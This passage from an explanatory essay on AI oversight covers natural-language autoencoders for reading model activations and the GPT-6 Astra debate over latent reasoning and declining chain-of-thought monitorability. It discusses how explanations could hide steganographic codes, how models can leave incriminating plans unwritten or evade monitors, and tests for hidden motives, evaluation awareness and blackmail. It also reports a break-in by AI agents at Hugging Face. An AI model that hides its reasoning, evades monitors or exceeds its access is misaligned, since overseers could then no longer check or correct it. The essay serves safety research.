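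The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer samples its words, so it learns by reinforcement learning instead and becomes more likely to write explanations that lead to good reconstructions. In simplified notation, its reward is

r = −log‖h − AR(z)‖² − β log(AV(z|h) / AV₀(z|h)),

where AV gives the verbalizer's current probability of writing z, AV₀ gives its probability at the start of reinforcement learning, and β is a weight. Averaged over explanations, the last term is a KL divergence that penalizes the verbalizer for drifting from the model it started as.

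An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an internal vector in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both models a *warm start*. They cut off passages of text at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five things a language model would most need to consider at each cutoff. They then trained the verbalizer to write these lists from the target model's vectors, and the reconstructor to produce the vectors from the lists.

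The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps added about the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

An FVE of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the variation out of the text. FVE weights each part of a vector by how much it varies, not by how much the target model uses it, so a small component that strongly affects the next layer barely changes the score. The logit lens can miss important content for the same reason.

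### Why the loss doesn't require true statements

If the verbalizer wrote "about a bakery" for every passage about dogs and "about a shipyard" for every passage about cats, the reconstructor could learn this pairing and rebuild the vectors just as well as it could from "dogs" and "cats".

The same holds for any scrambling of the explanations. Let π be a rule that replaces each possible explanation with a different one and never maps two explanations to the same one. If the verbalizer writes π(z) instead of z, and the reconstructor undoes the replacement before reading, then L doesn't change. The loss rewards explanations that distinguish one vector from another, whether or not they are true.

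The starting point favours true explanations. Both models can already process English, the warm start ties vectors to sensible summaries, and the drift penalty discourages moving away from them. This resembles the argument that a layer is readable because of its training history, and it has the same weakness, since further training can undo the effects of that history. The text also has plenty of room for a code, since 500 GPT-2 tokens have a nominal capacity of 7,800 bits.

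Another shortcut is to copy the input. A verbalizer that reproduced the passage word for word would allow good reconstruction but tell an overseer nothing about what the target model was doing with it. Explanations sometimes quote sentences from the passage, but they can't copy all of it because the passages are longer than the explanations are allowed to be.

### Evidence that the text stays readable

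In some early runs without the warm start, optimization pressure kept raising the bottleneck's score (FVE) while degrading its explanations into garbled text.

The main runs, which used the warm start and the drift penalty, went much better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for *steganography* by changing an explanation, giving the result to the reconstructor and measuring how far the FVE fell. A large drop would suggest that information was hidden in the wording or order. Paraphrasing, shuffling the bullet points and translating into French caused only small drops, and these didn't grow over training.

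Two other changes did lower the FVE substantially, and the drop may have grown late in training. One cut the explanation to two or three sentences, and the other rewrote it to be coherent, removing contradictory claims. The researchers reasonably point out that both changes remove information, so a drop doesn't prove that the explanations contain a code. The coherence result is still a little concerning. If the reconstructor does better with contradictory claims than without them, it is probably extracting information from statements that can't all be true, which an overseer who takes the explanation at face value can't do.

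Writing quality fell steadily during training, possibly in part because the verbalizer's reward used a logarithm. The researchers had added the logarithm to deal with a few very large errors, but it was no longer needed once they scaled all vectors to the same length. In informal experiments without it, training was slower, but the explanations were substantially better written and more coherent at the same FVE.

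False claims about the input were common from the start and stayed at about the same rate. For a passage on Korean history, one explanation got the general subject right but named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Broad claims about a passage's theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

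Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough optimization pressure would probably lead the method to steganography, though they haven't seen it happen. Their tests check for codes that depend on wording, order or language. These tests wouldn't detect the bakery and shipyard code, because the reconstructor would still map a reworded phrase like "concerns a bakery" to dogs.

### What the explanations get right

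On five tasks where the researchers knew something a vector should contain, such as a user's occupation, explanations became more informative during training. Some gains were small, such as Claude Opus 4.6's increase in accuracy from 83 to 86 percent on one classification task. Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than the two smaller Claude models throughout but did best on four of the five tasks, so FVE is a doubtful way to compare explanations across models.

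The explanations also helped the researchers find problems they could check independently. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations kept referring to Russian well before any Russian appeared, which made the researchers suspect faulty training data. They later found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

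A more direct test is to edit an explanation and see whether the target model's behaviour changes to match. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the explanation suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the text, rebuilt a vector from each version and added the difference to the model's own vector:

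h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖, with Δ = AR(z_edited) − AR(z),

where α sets the strength. The edit worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" becoming the most common endings. In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation led the model to give more odd numbers, and did so more effectively than adding a random vector.

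Both experiments show that the reconstructor can turn English into a vector whose effect on the model roughly matches the meaning of the words. They are weaker evidence that the verbalizer described the original vector correctly. A reconstructor that has learned to map the word "mouse" to a vector that pushes the model towards "mouse" might produce the same effect even if the verbalizer's explanation was wrong.

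The most important use for oversight is finding things a model doesn't write down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They explained the vectors at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the explanations mentioned such a suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that this method flagged 26 percent of transcripts from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1 percent of real conversations. The rate moved in the expected direction when the researchers strengthened or weakened the model's internal representation of being tested, and it tended to fall when they made the test prompts more realistic. This is good evidence that the explanations track something real, though the percentages depend on the arbitrary rule that one mention in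 50 explanations is enough to flag a transcript.

An explanation that mentions nothing suspicious is much less informative than one that does. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the explanations flagged fewer transcripts than Claude's own written reasoning did. The explanations left out a written suspicion even for the vectors right next to it.

The researchers also gave the method to AI agents auditing a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the agents found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, compared with under 3 percent for agents with other tools.

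### Starting from false explanations

In August 2026, another group of researchers tested how much readability depends on the starting point, using Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They used Anthropic's released code but changed the summaries in the warm start. The only other change was that they trained on 20,000 documents instead of 100,000.

They first tested useless text by ending every summary with a sentence declaring that Carthage must be destroyed. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its explanations with this sentence, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 100 of about 780 training iterations. Because the sentence is always the same, it carries no information about the vector, and it uses up part of a 150-token limit.

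The researchers then asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the summaries in ways that would be hard to remove, for example by comparing a list to the city's merchant networks. Carthage appeared in 9 percent of explanations after 100 iterations and 0.6 percent after 200. By the end of training, 0.2 percent mentioned it, and none of those expressed affection for it. Reinforcement learning seems to be good at removing irrelevant opinions that the warm start introduced.

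It was much less effective against falsehood. In the main experiment, Claude identified what a language model would be attending to at the end of each passage, then wrote a related but false summary. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft originated in medieval Portuguese fishing villages. Another copy of Claude later split the trained verbalizer's explanations into separate claims and scored how true each was of the passage, with partial credit. The researchers call this *plausibility* because nobody knows for certain what the vector encodes.

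| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE after training | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The verbalizer that began with false summaries ended up 99.3 percent implausible, yet the reconstructor could rebuild vectors from its explanations almost as well as from ordinary ones. On this model, improving reconstruction through reinforcement learning made the false verbalizer's explanations slightly more truthful but cut the plausibility of ordinary explanations by nearly two-thirds.

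The drift penalty may contribute to the result, because it keeps the verbalizer close to its starting point whether or not its initial summaries are accurate.

### How false text can support good reconstruction

The researchers suggest two explanations. One is that reconstruction depends almost entirely on a few true details. Even when writing false summaries, Claude almost always quoted the passage's last word correctly, and the final paragraph of a typical explanation is about that word. Earlier work had found that deleting the final paragraph ruins reconstruction, while deleting the others has little effect. When the researchers trained a version on final paragraphs only, it reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 iterations.

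This would be reassuring about hidden codes, since the useful part of the text is true and openly stated. It would also make a high FVE less impressive, because a score of 0.67 could mostly reflect the last word and its immediate context, which an overseer can already see in the transcript. However, reinforcement learning might have put other information into that paragraph, so the experiment doesn't prove that the rest of the vector is unimportant to the score.

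Alternatively, the false claims may be informative because they are false in a regular way. Claude made up different things for different passages, and the reconstructor could learn which inventions go with which subjects. In the textile example, a false history of the craft still shows that the passage is about a craft. The researchers compare this to *subliminal learning*, in which a model trained on number sequences from another model picks up that model's favourite animal, although the numbers have no apparent connection with animals.

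Both could be true. Deleting the final paragraph from the false explanations and measuring what the remaining text contributes would help separate them. If the false paragraphs contribute a lot, the pair has learned something close to the bakery and shipyard code, and the text will mislead an overseer who believes it, even though every measure of reconstruction looks good.

A fair assessment has to account for model size. Qwen2.5-7B is small and fairly old, and the researchers used a fifth of the documents with which Anthropic had reached an FVE of 0.75. The explanations for Claude Opus 4.6 were much better. In them, 64 percent of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28 percent of claims about named entities and 24 percent of claims about details. The false-claim rate for the Claude models also stayed roughly flat during training. However, Opus 4.6 had an FVE of only 0.61, lower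 than either Qwen version, so its more truthful explanations came with less accurate reconstruction.

Nobody has published the false-summary experiment on a model of that size. A larger model might find true descriptions easier to use and return to them, or it might be better at learning a false code. Since the loss itself does not reward true descriptions over false ones, the Qwen result is a reason not to assume that a larger model would return to true ones.

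Anwar and colleagues compare a Receiver with a Sentinel, and the same comparison would work here. The trained reconstructor is the Receiver, and the Sentinel would be a second reconstructor trained only on true summaries and never alongside the verbalizer. If the Receiver can rebuild vectors from an explanation and the Sentinel can't, that suggests the text is useful for some reason other than its ordinary meaning. It wouldn't prove this, because changes in style could also confuse the Sentinel.

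### Paraphrasing inside the training loop

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used paraphrasing only as a test after training. One proposal in response to their work is to paraphrase during training as well, using models unrelated to Claude. The concern is that the verbalizer, the reconstructor and the target model all start as copies of one model, so they share associations that people don't. For example, an unnecessary adjective in the second sentence might come to stand for a hidden goal, while the text still looked innocent.

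With a paraphraser P between the two models, the verbalizer's reward before the drift penalty becomes

r = −log‖h − AR(P(z))‖².

This is easy to add. The verbalizer needs only a score for each explanation, and the reconstructor reads P(z) instead of z, so no gradient has to pass through the paraphraser. It should also add little compute compared with training two full language models. If P drops the adjective or adds others, a code that relies on it gets no reward. Choosing at random among several unrelated paraphrasers would make it even harder to find a pattern of wording that survives all of them.

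Paraphrasing would probably work well against codes in word choice, punctuation and sentence order, but not against codes in meaning. If "about a bakery" is code for dogs, a good paraphraser may turn it into "concerns a shop that sells bread", and the reconstructor can learn that this means dogs too. The proposal's author thinks it very unlikely that a model could reliably hide something in meaning and get it through several paraphrasers. The false-summary experiment makes this less safe to assume, because its explanations were almost entirely false statements, which a faithful paraphraser would have kept.

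Training with paraphrasing also makes paraphrase tests less informative for auditors, because passing one shows only that training produced what it rewarded. If the pair has moved its code from wording to meaning, it will pass the test, and the overseer may trust the text more than before. Auditors would need a different test, such as the Sentinel above or a check of each claim against the passage. Checking claims could become part of the reward, but it would cover only statements about the input, since nobody can look up whether the target model was really planning a rhyme.

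### If the target model depended on the text

Only the verbalizer and the reconstructor are trained under this pressure. The target model is frozen, so it can't learn to hide anything from them. But for the same reason, even a completely accurate explanation doesn't limit what the target model can use. The model still has access to the whole vector, including the 20 to 40 percent of variation that the text fails to capture, and to its vectors in other layers. What the explanations reveal can depend heavily on the layer. In the auditing experiment, explanations of a layer just before the model's midpoint revealed the hidden motive, while explanations of a layer two-thirds of the way up mentioned individual odd behaviours but not the motive behind them.

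A designer could make the text a true bottleneck by replacing every vector in one layer with its reconstruction. Everything above that layer would then depend only on the explanations. If the designer replaced the vectors at only some positions, attention could still carry information from the other positions, bypassing the text. A single position may have little control over the model's behaviour. When researchers replaced the vector at the line break in Opus 4.6's rhyme with one rebuilt from the mouse version of the explanation, the behaviour didn't change, although the same replacement worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a different layer.

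Such a model would be extremely slow, since it would write hundreds of tokens of explanation for every token it processed. It would also lose any information the text leaves out. Further training could recover some of its ability but would create a risk, because it would reward any explanation that helps the upper layers produce a good answer, including one that carries a code in its wording or false claims. The text would be under much the same pressure as a written chain of thought, where models have learned to hide short messages far more easily than whole calculations.

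Training the target model against the explanations would create a different problem. If a developer penalizes the model whenever an explanation mentions deceiving a grader, the mentions may become rarer because the model stops planning to deceive, or because the plan moves to another layer or into a part of the vector that the verbalizer doesn't describe. When Skaf and colleagues penalized written words, their models learned to use substitutes, and a vector can encode information in many more ways than a list of banned words covers.

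Retraining the verbalizer on the changed model's vectors could bring some of the hidden content back into the text, because describing content that varies a lot would again help reconstruction, but content that varies little could stay out indefinitely. Using explanations to find and remove faulty training data, as Anthropic did in the Russian case, puts much less pressure on the model than rewarding it directly for what the explanations contain.

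This matters more as developers rely more on such tools. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved from trying to explain neural networks completely towards safety work meant to produce results in 6 to 18 months. One reason was that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking internally. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal vectors. Such monitors can help catch problems that reading the output misses, but Lindsey doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

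## OpenAI's Astra and computation between readable steps

Written reasoning can become less useful to an overseer even if it stays in plain English and contains no hidden code. A model that does more work between written tokens needs to write less, so less of its answer depends on readable text. This became a subject of public debate in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

### Reusing layers before each token

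An ordinary transformer runs each token through its stack of layers once. A model with *recurrent depth*, or a *looped transformer*, runs some of those layers several times before it chooses the next token. If A is the first group of layers, B is the group that repeats and C is the last group, then

h₀ = A(x), hᵢ = B(hᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, …, R, and p = softmax(W_U C(h_R)),

where x is the input and R is the number of loops. Suppose A and C have 10 layers each and B has 40. Running B once gives a depth of 60 layers, running it twice gives 100, and running it ten times gives 420. The model needs no extra weights for this, because B is the same set of layers each time. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes the commercial appeal as getting more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model.

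Coconut also reuses its layers, but it does so by feeding its final vector to the next position, so its hidden depth grows with every thought. Six thoughts and then an answer take seven consecutive passes through the whole stack. A looped model still outputs a word at the end of each pass, so with R fixed, its hidden depth is limited however long it reasons.

Through attention, later tokens can use the internal vectors of earlier ones, including conclusions the model hasn't written down. But if the model reaches a conclusion at layer 50 of 60, only the last ten layers at later positions can build on it. To reason further, the model has to write something down. More loops allow more reasoning before that point, and the vectors inside the loops are as exposed to training pressure as Coconut's thoughts, since gradients flow through both.

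### The dispute over Astra

The claim that Astra uses recurrent depth comes from a September 1 report in *The Information*, a technology news site, which relied on one anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. The report was calmer than many of the reactions to it. According to an excerpt in *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on the release, the report said the technique wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself, but people inside OpenAI and elsewhere were concerned about what would happen if developers pushed it further.

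Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He was responding to the article, before OpenAI published its safety results, and noted that the amount of hidden reasoning seemed limited. He mainly feared that OpenAI or others would scale it up until models reasoned almost entirely in vectors. He had recently helped investigate a break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and said the investigators relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning.

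Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the computational depth of its frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" caused by confused reporting. He also said monitoring was getting harder for reasons that didn't depend on architecture. Hashim notes that Pachocki didn't deny that OpenAI used recurrence, and that OpenAI referred questions to his post.

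Greenblatt and Pachocki had both signed a paper giving the same warning a year earlier. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) called written reasoning a fragile opportunity for safety and asked developers to consider how their decisions affected it. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the paper also asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and that under the European Union's code of practice, developers file this information with the EU's AI Office.

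The paper mainly argues that severe harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, would probably require planning too long to fit into one pass, so a monitor should have something to read. In his talk that November, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) was also optimistic because models struggle to keep information out of their reasoning even when told to. He listed a shift to latent reasoning among the threats to monitorability.

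### What a factor of two allows

Suppose GPT-4 could perform 100 consecutive steps per token and Astra could perform 200. For a calculation with 1,000 dependent steps, GPT-4 would need at least ten passes and would write down nine intermediate results. Astra would need at least five passes and would write down four. For a calculation with 150 dependent steps, GPT-4 would have to write down one intermediate result, while Astra could finish without writing any.

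So if Pachocki's figure is right, Astra can't carry on a long chain of reasoning without text, which counters the worst interpretation of the news. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had been alarmed, called this great news and concluded that opaque serial depth had increased only slightly.

The figure is less informative about how Astra compares with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and OpenAI has not published its depth. If OpenAI made its later models shallower to save money, Astra could be several times as deep as Sol and still be within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth.

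Depth also measures only the number of steps, not what each step accomplishes. A better-trained layer can do more, and a wide layer can do many things in parallel. An overseer would want to know which tasks the model can complete without writing out its reasoning, and can't work that out from the number of layers.

The figure is also not a commitment by OpenAI. A looped design makes depth unusually easy to increase, and Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, worried that OpenAI now had the option to increase it massively. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wasn't very worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but he saw a serious risk of a slide towards many loops. Nanda's view fits the evidence, and outside auditors could check the depth of Astra's successors.

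### Capability without written reasoning

A more direct test is to forbid a model from writing anything before its answer and see which problems it can still solve. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, an outside study, ran this test on 37 benchmarks, most of which required a single-token answer. Some of the accuracies follow.

| Test, with no written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
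|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 64% | 89% |
| ARC-AGI-1 abstract puzzles | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 abstract puzzles | 1% | 55% |
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen number puzzles | 3% | 15% |

The lookup test is the most direct test of depth because each lookup depends on the one before. Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without an error. It did poorly on sudoku and KenKen, so the gain is uneven.

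The study also tried to express the change as a *time horizon*, which is how long a person takes to do the tasks that a model gets right half the time. The usual method fits an S-shaped curve to success rates and finds where it crosses 50 percent. This gave 3.0 minutes for GPT-5.5. The method didn't work for Astra, because Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of the benchmarks and the suite had too few long tasks to show where it would start failing. Astra's fitted curve crossed 50 percent at 2.5 hours, but the uncertainty range had almost no upper limit.

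To get a usable number, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. Their best guess was 15 to 40 minutes. One commenter reasonably objected that Astra might well solve half of the tasks lasting two to four hours, and that the data supported only "somewhere north of 8 minutes". GPT-5.5's estimate of 3.0 minutes was also very uncertain, with a range of 0.84 to 62 minutes, so the accuracies in the table are stronger evidence of a jump than the ratio of the two horizons.

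Before the release, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also tested Astra without written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that AISI's estimate for mathematics was about 30 minutes, and gives 5 to 9 minutes as the estimate expected from Astra's general capabilities. AISI warned that it had little time for testing and that the result might be inflated if Astra had seen the problems in training.

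The outside study also found that extra hidden computation can help Astra even without more depth. The researchers added meaningless counting tokens ("1, 2, 3" and so on) after each question, which give a model more positions to compute in but no more consecutive steps. With 500 of them, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 points. Gains on other tests were smaller, and its score on one test fell. Pachocki's figure doesn't limit this kind of hidden computation.

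### Control over written reasoning

A model that doesn't need its written reasoning is harder to monitor if it can also control what that reasoning looks like. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were bad at controlling it. The paper describes more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing an ordinary benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain keywords. The score is the share of reasoning texts that follow the instruction.

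Scores for 13 models ranged from 0.1 to 15.4 percent. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Telling them they were being monitored raised the scores only slightly. Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning and reinforcement learning reduced it. One small open model's score fell more than tenfold during training.

OpenAI called the lowercase test a proxy, as writing in lowercase isn't the same as hiding a plan. It also proposed using the test as an early warning, and Astra's results provided that warning six months later. Among reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. The comparison uses texts of similar length because Astra tends to write less and short reasoning is easier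 to control.

Astra was also harder to monitor in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and can sometimes evade monitors when testers ask it to. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting significantly lower monitorability at most output lengths, even for monitors that see actions as well as reasoning. OpenAI also judged Astra better aligned than Sol, so a less monitorable model doesn't necessarily behave worse, but it does leave less evidence for checking that judgement.

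OpenAI found no sign of steganographic reasoning. When it asked Astra to solve an unrelated mathematics problem alongside its main task, a monitor with access to everything always detected it, though the monitor had been told to look for such a problem. OpenAI concluded that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

*Astra is hard to monitor* objects that a conspirator whose notebook the police read can still use it for train times. Similarly, a model could write out the innocent parts of a plan and leave only the incriminating part unwritten. This objection is strong because the model wouldn't need to write in code. The unwritten part still has to be small enough for the model to work out between tokens, which is why growth in that ability matters so much.

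### What drives the decline

When OpenAI released Astra, Tomek Korbak, then a researcher there, attributed the drop to a jump in intelligence rather than to architecture or direct pressure on the reasoning. He had found that control rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models. He had also found that, across generations, control rose with how capable models were without written reasoning.

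Pachocki (2026) gave a fuller account in *An Alien Mind*. OpenAI rewards the results of reasoning and avoids supervising the reasoning itself, so that training gives the model no direct reason to hide anything there. But models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Pachocki also cited models' growing skill at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining, which makes them more capable without writing out their reasoning.

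*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the decline was too large for general capability gains to fully explain. It adds that OpenAI should hope this is true, because OpenAI could fix a mistake in training or design, but a decline that comes with greater intelligence would continue with every better model.

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) separated some of these causes. As proxies for monitorability, it tracked how capable models are without written reasoning and how much control they have over their written reasoning.

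| Factor | Proxy it can raise |
|---|---|
| Lower perplexity after pretraining | Capability without written reasoning |
| Some changes of architecture | Capability without written reasoning |
| Reinforcement learning | Control over written reasoning |
| Training on model-generated data | Control over written reasoning |

*Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(tokenₜ | earlier tokens)),

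where N is the number of tokens. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better predictor scores lower. The link to hidden reasoning makes sense. Text often states the result of a calculation without the working, and a model can predict that result well only by doing the calculation before it writes the token.

This finding is more troubling than the one about architecture because a developer can leave out loops, but lowering perplexity is the purpose of pretraining. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for this finding, adds that looping can increase the effect, and asks all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models.

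The architecture result doesn't contradict Korbak, whose claim was about Astra, where the change may have been small. It confirms that the mechanism Greenblatt worried about is real. The reinforcement learning result is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's finding in March that such training reduced control. The earlier trend came from a small open model trained on mathematics, so it may not extend to large models trained on long tasks with tools and other agents.

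OpenAI calls the proxies imperfect. Both measure what a model could do, and a model that can solve a problem without writing out its working may still write it out. Even so, OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. Training of the kind Anwar and colleagues propose could make the written reasoning include more of what a model is doing, but it wouldn't make the model depend on that text again.

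AISI's evidence suggests that the trend extends beyond one company's account of one model. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews and expected the foundations of oversight to erode unless someone intervened. AISI then used its pre-release tests of frontier models to track the properties that make models monitorable. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.
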